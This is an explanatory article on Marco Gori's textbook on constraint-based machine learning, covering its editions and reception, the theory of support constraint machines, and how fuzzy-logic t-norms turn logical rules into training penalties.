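# Marco Gori's "Machine Learning: A Constraint-Based Approach" and the joining of learning and logic

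## The book, its main idea and its reception

*Machine Learning: A Constraint-Based Approach* is a university textbook by the Italian computer scientist Marco Gori. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a task from data instead of following instructions written for the task. Gori begins with constraints, which are conditions that the learned functions should satisfy, whereas textbooks on the subject usually begin with examples, such as photographs paired with the right answers. He counts both an example with its answer and a rule of logic as constraints, and he proposes to handle them with the same mathematics.

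### Gori and the two editions

Gori received his doctorate at Bologna in 1990 and has worked since 1995 at the University of Siena, where he heads the Siena Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAILab). His VideoLectures biography, *Marco Gori*, mentions a special interest in "bridging logic and learning" and WebCrow, a crossword-solving program that beat human competitors at a conference in 2006. He also helped introduce graph neural networks, which take sets of linked items as input, in a 2009 paper that the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR considers pioneering.

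Morgan Kaufmann, an imprint of Elsevier, published the 580-page first edition of Gori's *Machine Learning* in November 2017. The second edition, by Gori, Alessandro Betti and Stefano Melacci, followed in April 2023. Betti and Melacci were both researchers in Gori's department, and Melacci had already co-written several of the papers on which the theory is based with Gori.

The book's structure hardly changed between editions. The first two chapters present the general picture and the principles of learning. The next chapters cover linear-threshold machines (classifiers that add up weighted inputs and check whether the sum passes a threshold), kernel machines, deep architectures and constraints, followed by an epilogue and a chapter of answers. Appendices cover constrained optimization, regularization operators and the calculus of variations. On its page for the first edition, Elsevier recommends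 the book to advanced undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, and advertises 250 solved examples and exercises. Gori graded these on a difficulty scale borrowed from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which runs from warm-ups to research problems.

Much of this would fit in any textbook on the subject, but Gori calls Chapter 6, *Learning and Reasoning With Constraints*, "the most distinguishing chapter of the book" in its opening lines, which the online library O'Reilly reproduces. There he introduces constraint machines, which learn and draw inferences by looking for the simplest functions that satisfy the given constraints.

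The chapter was titled "Learning and Reasoning with Constraints" in 2017. In the second edition (2023), its title is "Learning from Constraints" according to the Texas A&M University library's record and "Learning with constraints" according to Elsevier's page. Both versions omit "reasoning". In its description of the book, Elsevier also cut a clause about treating symbolic knowledge bases as collections of constraints, but kept the promise to integrate logic with learning through many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true. These small changes in wording don't show that the authors had lost interest in logic.

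### What a learning machine does

Suppose the task is to sort research papers by subject. A program first turns each paper into a list of numbers, x, such as word counts. A person then gives some of the papers a label, y, which is +1 if the paper is about machine learning and −1 if it isn't. Learning from these pairs of x and y is called supervised learning. The learner searches for a function f whose value f(x) has the right sign for the labelled papers and, ideally, for unlabelled ones too.

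A loss function measures the error on each example. The squared loss, for instance, is (y − f(x))², which is zero when the output f(x) matches the label y and grows as the difference between them increases. Training adjusts f until the total loss is low.

A flexible function can fit every labelled paper and still swing wildly between them, so low loss on those papers is not enough. Regularization therefore adds to the training objective a term that grows with the complexity of f. For a function of one variable, Gnecco, Gori and colleagues (2015), in *Foundations of Support Constraint Machines*, give the example of a weighted sum of two integrals, one of f² and one of the square of its slope. A steep or jagged function makes this term large, so training favours the smoother of two functions that fit the labels equally well. Gnecco and colleagues call this preference the parsimony principle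 and trace it to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation.

The function f itself can take several forms. A neural network is a chain of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and hands the output to the next layer. Training changes the weights, and a network with many layers is a "deep" one. A kernel machine works by comparison with stored examples. It computes

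f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₘK(x, xₘ),

where x₁ to xₘ are the stored examples, K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the coefficients α. A common choice of K is the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which is highest when the two inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they separate. The support vector machine is the best-known learner of this type, and Gori's theory grew out of it.

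Both kinds of machine store their knowledge of research papers in many weights or coefficients, none of which alone represents a statement such as "papers on neural networks are papers on machine learning". Researchers call knowledge in this form sub-symbolic. Symbolic AI, the older tradition, stores such statements explicitly and derives conclusions from them by logical deduction.

The two traditions separated partly because they suit different problems. A deduction program needs precisely stated facts, which a photograph or scanned letter does not provide. A learning program can handle noisy input, but it needs many examples and, in its ordinary form, cannot be given a fact directly. Their mathematics also differs. Statements in classical logic are either true or false, whereas training adjusts numbers in small steps and works best on quantities that change smoothly. Researchers who wanted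 both have often built hybrids, in which one module holds the rules and another does the learning. Gnecco and colleagues dismiss these as a "mere combination of different modules". Other researchers had joined logic to probability theory, or built background knowledge into the similarity measure of a kernel machine. Gori and his co-authors wanted a single theory in which rules enter the training objective in the same way as examples.

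### Examples and rules as constraints

Gnecco and colleagues begin their case for a single theory by listing pieces of knowledge from different fields and writing each one as an equation or inequality on the outputs of the learned functions.

A labelled pair (x, y) becomes the constraint y·f(x) − 1 ≥ 0, so f(x) must be at least 1 when the label y is +1 and at most −1 when it is −1. Because people make labelling mistakes, in practice this is a soft constraint, which the learner may violate but incurs a penalty for doing so.

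Another example is a classifier that sorts inputs into three classes and returns a probability for each. Its outputs must satisfy f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) = 1, with each term at least zero, for every possible x. This follows from the definition of probability, so it requires no labeled data. It is usually treated as a hard constraint, which no acceptable solution may violate.

The logical rule comes from document classification: every paper that deals with both numerical analysis and neural networks is also a machine learning paper. Let na(x), nn(x) and ml(x) be three learned functions that return, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far paper x belongs to each subject. The rule then becomes

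na(x) · nn(x) · (1 − ml(x)) ≤ ε for every x,

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose the machine rates a paper 0.9 for numerical analysis, 0.8 for neural networks and only 0.1 for machine learning. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, a clear violation. Raise the machine learning score to 0.95 and the product falls to 0.036. If the paper has nothing to do with neural networks, nn(x) is zero and so is the product, whatever value ml(x) takes, which is right, because the rule has no bearing on such a paper. (Multiplication stands in for "and" here, and it is one choice among several.)

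Once all three are in this form, the labelled pair and the rule differ mainly in where they apply. The pair restricts f at a single point, while the rule restricts three functions at every point, including papers that nobody has labelled. This makes rules promising in practice, because labelling takes human effort, while a program can check a rule on as many unlabelled papers as it can collect.

A medical entry in the same list is a rule for diagnosing Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder, from six features that linguistic tests detect. If the first is above 3, the second is at most 4, and so on through all six, the patient has the condition. Gnecco and colleagues point out that this rule is equivalent to a labelled example whose input is a six-dimensional box in the space of scores and whose label is +1. An ordinary labelled example is the special case in which the box is a single point.

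Almost any requirement can be written as an inequality, and the inequality for the labelled pair was already standard in support vector machines. The claim is therefore interesting only if one theory can also describe the best function when some of the conditions cover infinitely many points. Gnecco and colleagues set out to prove that it can. In their list of conditions, they mark the one on probabilities as typically hard and the logical rule as typically soft. A trained machine can break a soft rule, even if examples and rules share a notation and a theory.

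### From a lecture to a research chair

The idea predates the book by almost a decade. Gnecco and colleagues find a first insight into it in a paper Gori published in 2009, and SAILab lists talks from as early as December 2008 under the name "semantic-based regularization". The name fits because the objective penalizes complexity, as in ordinary regularization, and also penalizes outputs that conflict with what is known about the meaning of the categories.

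In the 2010 conference paper *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints* (openly available since 2024), Michelangelo Diligenti, Gori and two colleagues trained kernel machines on an objective with three parts: the loss on labelled examples, a regularization term, and a penalty for breaking the logical constraints that relate the predicates to one another. A predicate is a property that an object has or lacks, such as "is about neural networks".

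In the spring of 2011, Gori worked through the theory in nine seminars at Siena, and that September he presented it in a keynote at the European machine learning conference in Athens. The lecture's abstract, Gori's *Learning from Constraints* (2011), already contains the book's central claim, that "supervised examples and logic predicates" can both be translated into constraints. According to the slide outline at VideoLectures, *Learning from constraints* (2011), he began with labelled examples from medicine, handwriting and text, moved on to the motion of brightness patterns in video, and then turned to logic. His subtitle was "Bridging perception and symbolic reasoning".

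In the lecture, Gori also argued that a learner which deals with the easy constraints first will tend to develop deep architectures. He suggested that the stages of children's mental development might come from general facts about optimization, with biology playing a smaller part than psychologists suppose. The mathematical theory of constraints doesn't depend on this suggestion about psychology.

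The 2015 paper brought the scattered results together, and the 2017 textbook presented them to students. Gori's biography at IEEE Xplore, *Marco Gori*, describes the book as "a unified view of his approach". From 2019 to 2023, Gori held a research chair at the French artificial intelligence institute 3IA Côte d'Azur. Its topic was "Learning and reasoning with constraints", which is also the title of chapter 6 in the book's first edition. The institute's *Chairholder* page describes the theory as a bridge between knowledge expressed in logic and concepts that a machine learns from data. The University of Siena's repository record for *Machine Learning* (2024) lists the full text of the second edition under restricted access, but the papers on the theory are free to read.

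### Reception

The book has few published reviews. Andreas Wichert reviewed it for zbMATH, a database of reviews of mathematical literature, and called it "highly recommended for a machine learning course or self study". Wichert also picked out its main idea, the combination of symbolic constraints with sub-symbolic representations. But Elsevier selected these lines to sell the book, so they don't show whether Wichert had any reservations.

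Gori's own web page, *Marco Gori*, displays endorsements from three well-known researchers. Tomaso Poggio of MIT calls the book "a real tour-de-force". Yoshua Bengio of Montreal welcomes its broad view of learning as satisfying constraints, whether perceptual or symbolic, soft or hard. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, finds it "fairly comprehensive and original". None of the three compares the constraint-based method with alternatives. Authors choose their endorsements, so these are weaker evidence than reviews. Poggio was also likely to be sympathetic. Gnecco and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by him and Federico Girosi as taking a similar approach, limited to soft constraints at single points.

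There is also little evidence that the book is used in teaching. SAILab's page for *Machine Learning* offers slides, which Gori prepared with Lisa Graziani, for the introduction and the chapters on kernel machines and deep architectures, but none for chapter 6. The slides therefore cover the parts of the book that overlap most with other courses. Gori still teaches at the University of Siena, whose staff page, *GORI MARCO*, lists him on a master's programme in artificial intelligence and automation engineering for 2026/2027 but doesn't name a textbook. The 2023 edition suggests some demand, since a publisher is unlikely to commission a second edition of a book that nobody buys, but it is little evidence of how many readers reached the material on constraints.

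In research, the clearest uptake of the approach has been in Gori's own group, SAILab. Its list of publications on learning from constraints has about fifty items from 2009 to 2019, with applications as varied as text tagging, facial expressions and protein annotation. Nearly all have at least one author from the group.

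## How a machine learns from constraints

Gnecco and colleagues express a constraint as φ(x, f(x)) = 0 for every input x. The function φ is zero exactly when the output f(x) is acceptable for the input x. For the rule that three class probabilities add up to one, φ is f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) − 1. The machine must then find the function that minimizes a smoothness measure among all those that satisfy the constraint.

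### Measuring simplicity

Written out, the one-variable measure that Gnecco and colleagues use as their example is

b₀ ∫ f(x)² dx + b₁ ∫ f′(x)² dx,

where f′ is the slope of f, and b₀ and b₁ are weights that the designer chooses. The first term penalizes large outputs, positive or negative. The second penalizes steepness. Take sin x and sin 5x between 0 and 2π. The first integral is π for both curves, since they rise and fall by the same amount. The second is π for sin x and 25π for sin 5x, because the slope is up to five times as steep and the measure squares it.

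Without any constraints, the simplest function is zero everywhere, so the shape of the solution comes entirely from the constraints. If the machine learns several functions, the measure adds up their separate scores, so only the constraints link the functions to one another.

Gori illustrated the parsimony principle in a 2012 lecture in Vienna with a classic problem from computer vision, which is to work out how each point in a video is moving. Let E be the brightness of a pixel, and u and v its horizontal and vertical speeds. If a moving point keeps its brightness, then

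(∂E/∂x)u + (∂E/∂y)v + ∂E/∂t = 0

at every pixel. This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many patterns of motion fit the same video. The parsimony principle settles the matter by choosing the smoothest one.

### Points, regions and totals

Labelled examples apply at single points and logical rules apply over whole regions, but a constraint can also apply to a global quantity. For instance, if f is a probability density, its integral over all inputs must equal 1, which cannot be checked from any single value of f. Gnecco and colleagues call constraints on regions "holonomic" and constraints on global quantities "isoperimetric". The second name comes from the ancient problem of enclosing the largest area with a boundary of fixed length. Any of these constraints can be an equation or an inequality. The 2015 theory does not cover constraints involving the derivatives of f that cannot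 be reduced by integration to conditions on f itself.

### Hard and soft constraints

The machine adds the penalty for a soft constraint to the smoothness measure. If the constraint covers a region, the penalty is the average size of the violation, weighted by p(x), the probability density of the inputs. Gnecco and colleagues also allow a weight called the "belief" in a constraint, so a designer can trust some rules more than others.

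Suppose that a label says the output at some input should be 0, while a rule says it should be 1. If both are hard, no function can satisfy them. If both are soft, the machine can minimize

f² + λ(f − 1)²,

where λ is the weight of the rule relative to the label. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2f + 2λ(f − 1) = 0, so f = λ/(1 + λ). The output is 0.5 when λ = 1, 0.9 when λ = 9, and 0.99 when λ = 99. It always falls short of 1 by 1/(1 + λ), so the machine obeys the rule fully only in the limit, as λ goes to infinity.

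In *Learning with hard constraints as a limit case*, Gnecco, Gori and colleagues (2016) proved a result of this kind for whole functions. They compared two learners given the same finite set of points and target values. One must hit every target exactly, while the other may miss but has its squared errors penalized with weight μ. As μ goes to infinity, the second learner's solution approaches the first's. For a single point with target y, their formula reduces to yλ/(1 + λ), where λ is now μ times the height of the kernel, divided by the weight on smoothness. This is the same curve as in the example above, but here no label contradicts the target. The preference for smoothness alone keeps the output short of the target, so a soft constraint can remain slightly violated even when all the evidence agrees with it.

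The proof covers linear equations at finitely many points. Gnecco and colleagues expected it to extend to problems that mix hard and soft constraints, but did not prove this in the paper. The proof also does not cover the rule about machine learning papers, which multiplies three learned functions together and applies to every possible paper. The limit matters in practice because hard constraints are usually more difficult to compute with, so programmers often replace them with a series of soft problems with rising penalties. A program has to stop at a finite penalty, so a small violation can remain.

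### Constraint reactions

The main theorem of the 2015 paper describes what the best function looks like. In *Learning as Constraint Reactions*, Gnecco, Gori and colleagues compare the theorem's central idea to a reaction force in mechanics. A table pushes back on a book with just enough force to hold it up. In learning, the smoothness measure pulls f towards zero and the constraints push back.

The derivation starts from a function f* that is already the best. Any small change to f* that the constraints permit must leave the smoothness measure the same or make it worse, since otherwise f* would not be the best. The calculus of variations, which is the branch of mathematics for optimizing whole functions, turns this condition into an equation that holds at every x:

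Lf*(x) + λ(x)∇φ(x, f*(x)) = 0.

Here L is an operator that comes from the smoothness measure. For the one-variable measure above, Lf is b₀f − b₁f″, where f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient ∇φ is the direction in which a change in the outputs alters φ fastest. The factor λ(x) is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how strongly the constraint has to act at x. Unlike the λ in the earlier example, it is not chosen in advance.

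Moving the second term to the other side gives Lf* = ω, where ω is the reaction of the constraint:

- for a hard constraint, ω(x) = −λ(x)∇φ(x, f*(x));
- for a soft constraint, ω(x) = −p(x)∇φ(x, f*(x)), with φ now standing for the penalty.

The two formulas differ only in how strongly the constraint pushes. A hard constraint pushes as strongly as needed to prevent a violation, and the machine has to find that strength. A soft constraint pushes in proportion to p(x), which the machine can estimate from unlabelled data. A soft constraint therefore has little influence on rare inputs, where the machine may break the rule with little penalty.

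The last step is to recover f* from its reactions. Let g be the function that results from a unit push at a single point. Because L is linear, the effects of many pushes add up, and

f* = g ∗ ω₁ + g ∗ ω₂ + … + g ∗ ωₘ,

with one term for each of the m constraints. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which works like blurring a photograph: it replaces every point of the reaction with a copy of g, scaled to the strength of the reaction there, and adds up the copies. The best function is thus the sum of the blurred reactions, and g plays the part of the kernel K in a kernel machine.

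For hard constraints over regions, the theorem applies only if there are fewer constraints than functions to learn and no constraint duplicates another. It describes any locally best solution, and there may be several. Gnecco and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if some technical conditions hold and the hard constraints are convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable functions is also acceptable.

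A labelled example at the point xₖ has a reaction concentrated at that point. Blurring it produces one copy of g. If g is Gaussian, this copy is a bump proportional to e^(−(x − xₖ)²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. With many examples, the solution is a sum of bumps, which is an ordinary kernel machine. Under squared loss, the coefficient of each bump is proportional to yₖ − f*(xₖ), the error that remains at that example after training, so an example fitted perfectly would contribute nothing to the sum.

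Now replace the example with a soft rule that f(x) should be 1 everywhere between a and b. The reaction is a rectangle over the interval, and blurring it gives a plateau with sloping sides:

erf((x − a)/σ) − erf((x − b)/σ),

where erf is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. (For the Gaussian above, the divisor should be √2·σ, which only makes the sides less steep.) With a = 0, b = 10 and σ = 1, the corrected curve has its full height in the middle of the interval, half of it at the edges, and about 2% of it two units outside. As a and b move together, the plateau narrows into the bump of a labelled example.

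The rectangle requires an equal reaction at every point in the interval. For classification rules, Gnecco and colleagues ensure this by assuming that f either falls short of the required value throughout the region or exceeds it throughout, which needs checking after training. There is no reaction where f exceeds the value, so the plateau appears only when the machine hasn't fully met the rule, even if f has the right sign and the classification is correct.

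The one-variable measure above produces a pointed peak, proportional to e^(−|x|√(b₀/b₁)), rather than a Gaussian, because it penalizes no derivative beyond the first. An exact Gaussian requires a penalty on derivatives of every order, which the theorem does not cover. Gnecco and colleagues closely approximate the Gaussian by cutting off the series of penalties at a high order.

A hard constraint can also have a simple solution. Suppose two functions must add up to a known smooth function b(x) at every x, and the smoothness measure weights them equally. The formula for linear constraints in the 2015 paper then gives f₁(x) = f₂(x) = b(x)/2. This equal split is the smoothest one, and it satisfies the constraint at every input, including those that never appeared in training.

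Some constraints have no reaction anywhere. An inequality that f* satisfies with room to spare is one example, and the machine could drop it without changing the solution. Gnecco and colleagues call the constraints that do have a reaction "support constraints", after the support vectors of a support vector machine, which are the only training examples that affect its decisions. A support constraint machine is any procedure that finds a best solution and expresses it through these reactions.

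In most of the applications that Gnecco and colleagues review, the program checks each rule on a sample of unlabelled inputs and penalizes the violations it finds there, instead of using the special kernels that come from regions. The solution is again a sum of ordinary bumps, so existing software for kernel machines can compute it. But the program then enforces each rule only at the sampled inputs, although the rule is about all inputs, and inputs with many features may require a very large sample.

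### A neural network as a set of constraints

The theorem concerns kernel machines, but the language of constraints also fits neural networks. Gori (2018), in *Learning and Inference with Constraints*, uses the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, x₃ and x₄, and an output unit, x₅. Each unit's equation becomes a hard constraint:

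x₃ − σ(w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂ + b₃) = 0,
x₄ − σ(w₄₁x₁ + w₄₂x₂ + b₄) = 0,
x₅ − σ(w₅₃x₃ + w₅₄x₄ + b₅) = 0.

In these equations, σ is the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, and each b is an adjustable constant. The three equations must hold for all four combinations of inputs, which makes twelve constraints. The labels add four more by requiring x₅ = 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and x₅ = 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Elsewhere in the slides, Gori measures the simplicity of a network by the size of its weights and the activity of its units, whereas the kernel theory uses integrals of derivatives.

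Betti, Gori and Marra (2018), in *Backpropagation and Biological Plausibility*, relate the Lagrange multipliers in such a network to backpropagation, the standard training method. Backpropagation runs forward through the layers to compute the outputs, then backward to calculate an error term for each unit. If the unit equations hold exactly and the multipliers are in balance, the multipliers are these error terms with the sign reversed. Betti and colleagues credit Yann LeCun with deriving backpropagation this way in 1988.

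Betti and colleagues propose an algorithm that lets the equations fail during training. It treats the weights, the unit outputs and the multipliers as separate unknowns. It adjusts the weights and outputs to lower the objective, and raises or lowers each multiplier according to the error in its equation. Each adjustment needs information only from neighbouring units, which they consider more plausible for a brain than a signal that travels back through the whole network. They also show that, with a penalty on activity, some units can end up with zero output and a zero multiplier. These "straw neurons" can be removed, leaving the "support neurons", much as a support constraint machine can drop constraints that have no reaction.

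In *Local Propagation in Constraint-based Neural Networks* (2020), Marra, Tiezzi and colleagues tested this method and found that it can train both shallow and deep networks. The method is attractive because all the layers can update at the same time, though they did not aim to outperform backpropagation. They also tried ignoring mismatches smaller than a tolerance ε, which stabilizes training but may harm predictions if ε is too large. After training, the network computes its outputs layer by layer in the usual way, so the unit equations hold exactly whatever the weights are. This computation does not enforce logical rules about the outputs, so those rules are not guaranteed to hold.

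### Open problems and learning over time

Gnecco and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in the theorem. The reactions determine f*, but calculating them usually requires knowing f*, because the gradient depends on its values. For soft constraints, they propose starting with a guess, calculating its reactions, blurring them to get a better guess, and repeating. This converges to a unique solution if every round brings any two guesses closer together. They work through the case of quadratic constraints and leave a full analysis to later research.

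Another difficulty is that many useful constraints are not convex, including the product rule for machine learning papers. Training can then settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Gnecco and colleagues suggest training from several starting points, or beginning with a strong preference for smoothness and gradually relaxing it. They also suggest starting with only some of the constraints, which is the idea behind the two-stage training that Gori's group used for logical rules.

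The 2015 theory also assumes that somebody supplies the constraints. Gnecco and colleagues conjectured that a machine could learn them in stages, using the functions learned at one stage as fixed constraints at the next. Gabriele Ciravegna, Gori and three colleagues returned to the problem of learning constraints in *A constraint-based approach to learning and explanation* (2020). Barbiero's code library *constraint-learning* (2020) lists this paper under the learning of constraints, separately from work on learning with them.

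Finally, the theory leaves out time. It describes how to find one best function for a fixed problem, whereas people and animals learn continuously. Betti and colleagues encountered this limitation in 2018, because their algorithm keeps a separate set of outputs and multipliers for every training example. If examples arrive in a stream and the machine doesn't store these values, it has to predict them.

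In *Collectionless Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gori and Melacci start from the data stream. Under their "collectionless principle", a machine uses each moment's data to update its internal representation of the world, but may not store the data or the sequence of its internal states. They call the position "purposely extreme" and hope it will push researchers towards machines that organize what they learn, as people do. They also expect it to spread computation more widely and so reduce the concentration of power in companies and governments. *An Introduction to Cognidynamics* (2024) supports the principle by noting that animals learn without storing the patterns they meet, and that symbolic AI already manages largely without data collections. *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark for continual learning and for reasoning about rules that unfold over time, cites the 2023 paper.

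The collectionless principle is hard to reconcile with the earlier mathematics. A collectionless machine could not store the examples that a kernel machine needs, or the sample of unlabelled inputs that the usual way of applying a soft rule requires.

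## How logical rules become constraints

The theory so far assumes that each constraint is already a mathematical formula. A logical rule contains words such as "and", "not" and "for all", so someone has to turn it into arithmetic before a learner can use it. *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with First-Order Logic Constraints* (Diligenti, Gori and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

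### From a rule to a number

Under the earlier rule, every paper on both numerical analysis and neural networks is also a machine learning paper. The rule's three predicates are the learned functions na, nn and ml. A kernel machine can return any number, so the program replaces outputs below 0 with 0 and outputs above 1 with 1. Labels are now 1 for true and 0 for false, instead of +1 and −1.

NOT a becomes 1 − a. AND becomes a t-norm, a function T(a, b) for which the order and grouping of the inputs do not affect the result, raising an input never lowers the result, and T(a, 1) = a. All t-norms agree with ordinary AND when every input is 0 or 1, but they differ for values in between.

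The other connectives follow from these two. "A or B" means A and B are not both false, and "if A then C" means A is never true while C is false. The table shows the results for three common t-norms. Its last row gives the penalty (1 minus the truth of the rule) for a paper with na = 0.9, nn = 0.8 and ml = 0.3.

| | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ab | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) |
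| A or B | a + b − ab | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) |
| If A then C | 1 − a + ac | min(1, 1 − a + c) | max(1 − a, c) |
| Penalty in the example | 0.504 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The product penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the two premises together are true to degree 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The rule is true to degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4.

Diligenti and colleagues replace the remaining part of the rule, "for every paper", with an average of the penalty over all the papers they have, labelled and unlabelled. A few violations therefore raise the rule's penalty only slightly. If one paper in a hundred has a penalty of 0.504 and the rest have none, the rule's penalty is only 0.005.

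"There exists" becomes a long OR over the same sample, which works only if the sample contains a suitable case. Rules about pairs of papers take a lot of computation, because a thousand papers make a million pairs. Diligenti and colleagues reduce the number by counting only pairs with a known relation, such as one paper linking to the other.

### The training objective and its two stages

The program then minimizes the three-part objective

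E(f) = R(f) + N(f) + V(f),

where R is the loss on the labelled papers, N is the smoothness measure and V is the weighted sum of the rule penalties.

N pulls every output towards 0, which here means "false". *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints* describes this bias as useful where it is important to avoid false positives. But the example rule does not stop the bias from going too far, because a machine that returns 0 for all three subjects satisfies the rule perfectly.

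The objective is convex without V, but adding the product penalty makes it non-convex. A paper satisfies the rule if na = 1, nn = 0 and ml = 0, or if na = 0, nn = 1 and ml = 0. At the midpoint, where the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the penalty is 0.25. The objective can therefore have several local minima, some lower than others.

Diligenti and colleagues deal with this by training in two stages. They first set the weights of all the rules to zero and fit the labels until training settles, then switch the rules on. If the labels and the rules agree, the machine's outputs already nearly satisfy the rules on labelled papers when the second stage begins, and most of the remaining violations are on unlabelled ones. Training is then likely to start closer to the best valley than from a random position, though this is not guaranteed. The 2010 paper calls the first stage "Piagetian initialization"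 after the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how children's thinking develops in stages.

Another remedy is to choose a translation that keeps the problem convex. *Conditions for Unnecessary Logical Constraints in Kernel Machines* (Giannini and Maggini, 2019) uses a restricted part of Łukasiewicz logic in which every penalty is the largest of several linear functions. The example's penalty becomes max(0, na + nn − ml − 1). Quadratic programming, a standard method for convex problems, can then find the best solution directly. *On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning* (2018) extends this to soft rules. The restriction excludes some formulas. It also makes the penalty zero at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rule has no effect on a paper the machine is quite unsure about.

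### Satisfying a rule by denying its premises

A derivative shows how the penalty responds to a small change in one output. For the product penalty na × nn × (1 − ml) in the example, the three derivatives are:

- for ml, −0.9 × 0.8 = −0.72;
- for na, 0.8 × 0.7 = +0.56;
- for nn, 0.9 × 0.7 = +0.63.

Training moves each output against the sign of its derivative, so it raises the machine learning score, as the rule's author presumably intended, but also lowers the other two scores almost as strongly. The Łukasiewicz penalty has derivatives of −1, +1 and +1, so it pushes equally on all three.

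If training could move the three outputs directly, in proportion to these derivatives, with no labels and no preference for smoothness, na would fall to 0.57 and nn to 0.39 by the time ml reached 1. The rule would hold, but the machine would no longer class the paper as about neural networks. If ml started at 0.1 instead of 0.3, nn would reach zero first, while ml was still at 0.59, so the machine would satisfy the rule mainly by giving the paper a score of zero for neural networks.

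In practice, the outputs share weights or kernels across many papers, and labels constrain some of the outputs. But the signs are the same in every rule of this form. The 2010 paper derives them for any "or" of plain and negated predicates, so the penalty never pushes a premise up or a conclusion down.

Lowering a premise's truth value is logically valid, because if all ravens are black and an object isn't black, then it isn't a raven. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) argue in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that this is usually the right correction. If a network reports a raven that isn't black, it may have the colour or the species wrong, or it may have found a real exception. It most likely has the species wrong, because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than it contains ravens.

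They tested this on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images and rules such as "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit". With product operators throughout, only 8% of the total correction went to conclusions. About 72% of that correction was in the right direction, compared with 99% of the correction to premises. But most pairs of images are not both zeros, so lowering premises at random would be right about as often.

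A better test is to stop the rules from lowering the truth values of premises. One form of implication from Gödel's logic does this, because it only raises the truth value of the conclusion. When van Krieken and colleagues used it, just 5% of the correction was right, and the network recognized digits less accurately than one trained on the labels alone. They conclude that researchers should embrace corrections to premises.

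That works for digits, but it is less reassuring when the rule is a safety requirement such as "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake". A system could formally satisfy this rule better by learning to report fewer pedestrians. Labels for the premises are the obvious protection, and the two-stage method at least fits those labels before the rules can lower the premises' truth values.

### What the choice of t-norm changes

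Labels can also be written as rules. For an output f and a label y, the rule is "f if and only if y", which combines "if f then y" with "if y then f". In Łukasiewicz logic, these two implications have truth values min(1, 1 − f + y) and min(1, 1 − y + f). At least one of these values is always 1 and the other is 1 − |f − y|, so the penalty for the pair is |f − y|, the absolute error, which is a standard loss function. A labelled example is therefore a special case of a logical rule, as Gori claimed, and the choice of t-norm determines the loss function.

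The product translation works less well because it can penalize a rule that is always true. The penalty for "if A then B" is a(1 − b), and the penalty for "if B then A" is b(1 − a). When B is A itself, the two rules together become "A if and only if A", which is true whatever A is, but their penalties add up to 2a(1 − a), which is 0.5 when a = 0.5. Training would push a towards 0 or 1 to reduce this penalty, although the rule contains no information about A.

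*T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (Marra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019), which Gori co-wrote, removes this fault. It starts with a generator, a decreasing function g with g(1) = 0. The generator determines the t-norm: if A and B have truth values a and b, then g of the truth value of "A and B" is g(a) + g(b), up to a ceiling in some cases. The paper also uses g as the loss. Setting g(a) = 1 − a gives Łukasiewicz logic and the absolute error. Setting g(a) = −log a gives the product t-norm and, for labels, cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms* (Giannini, Marra and colleagues, 2019) had already made this connection for labels alone.

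In this scheme, "A if and only if B" has the penalty |g(a) − g(b)|, which is zero whenever a and b are equal. "For all" is treated as a long AND, so it becomes a sum of losses. Marra and colleagues point out that the average used in earlier work has no such justification in logic.

For the machine learning paper, the product generator gives a penalty of

max(0, g(ml) − g(na) − g(nn)) = log(0.72/0.3) ≈ 0.88.

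The derivatives are now −3.33 for ml, +1.11 for na and +1.25 for nn, so the conclusion receives by far the strongest push. The digit experiments suggest that this does not solve the problem with premises. When Van Krieken and colleagues tested this combination of product logic, logarithm and implication, 62% of the correction went to conclusions, but only 4% of that part was right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The network did slightly worse than one trained without rules.

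The combinations that did best in their tests mixed operators from different t-norms and so broke some of the usual laws of logic, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single principled translation. However, this result comes from one small image task, and the two groups partly agree, since van Krieken and colleagues also found that summing logarithms was the best way to handle "for all". *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems (2024)* repeats the analysis of implications, including the criticism that some give no signal once the conclusion scores as high as the premise, even if both are uncertain.

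Marra and colleagues measured how fast a network learns to sort 3,312 scientific papers into six subjects when trained with different generators. The network learned faster with generators that grow without limit as the truth value a approaches zero, such as −log a, than with bounded ones, because the unbounded generators penalize bad mistakes more heavily. But the test used only labels, so it does not settle the argument about implications.

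### Fuzzy truth and probability

A score of 0.9 for neural networks could mean that the paper is largely about them, or that it is 90% likely to be about them. Fuzzy logic was designed for the first meaning, to handle vague words such as "tall", but most classifiers produce something closer to the second. Van Krieken and colleagues give a simple example of the difference. If A has probability 0.5, then "A or A" also has probability 0.5, but Łukasiewicz logic gives it a truth value of 1.

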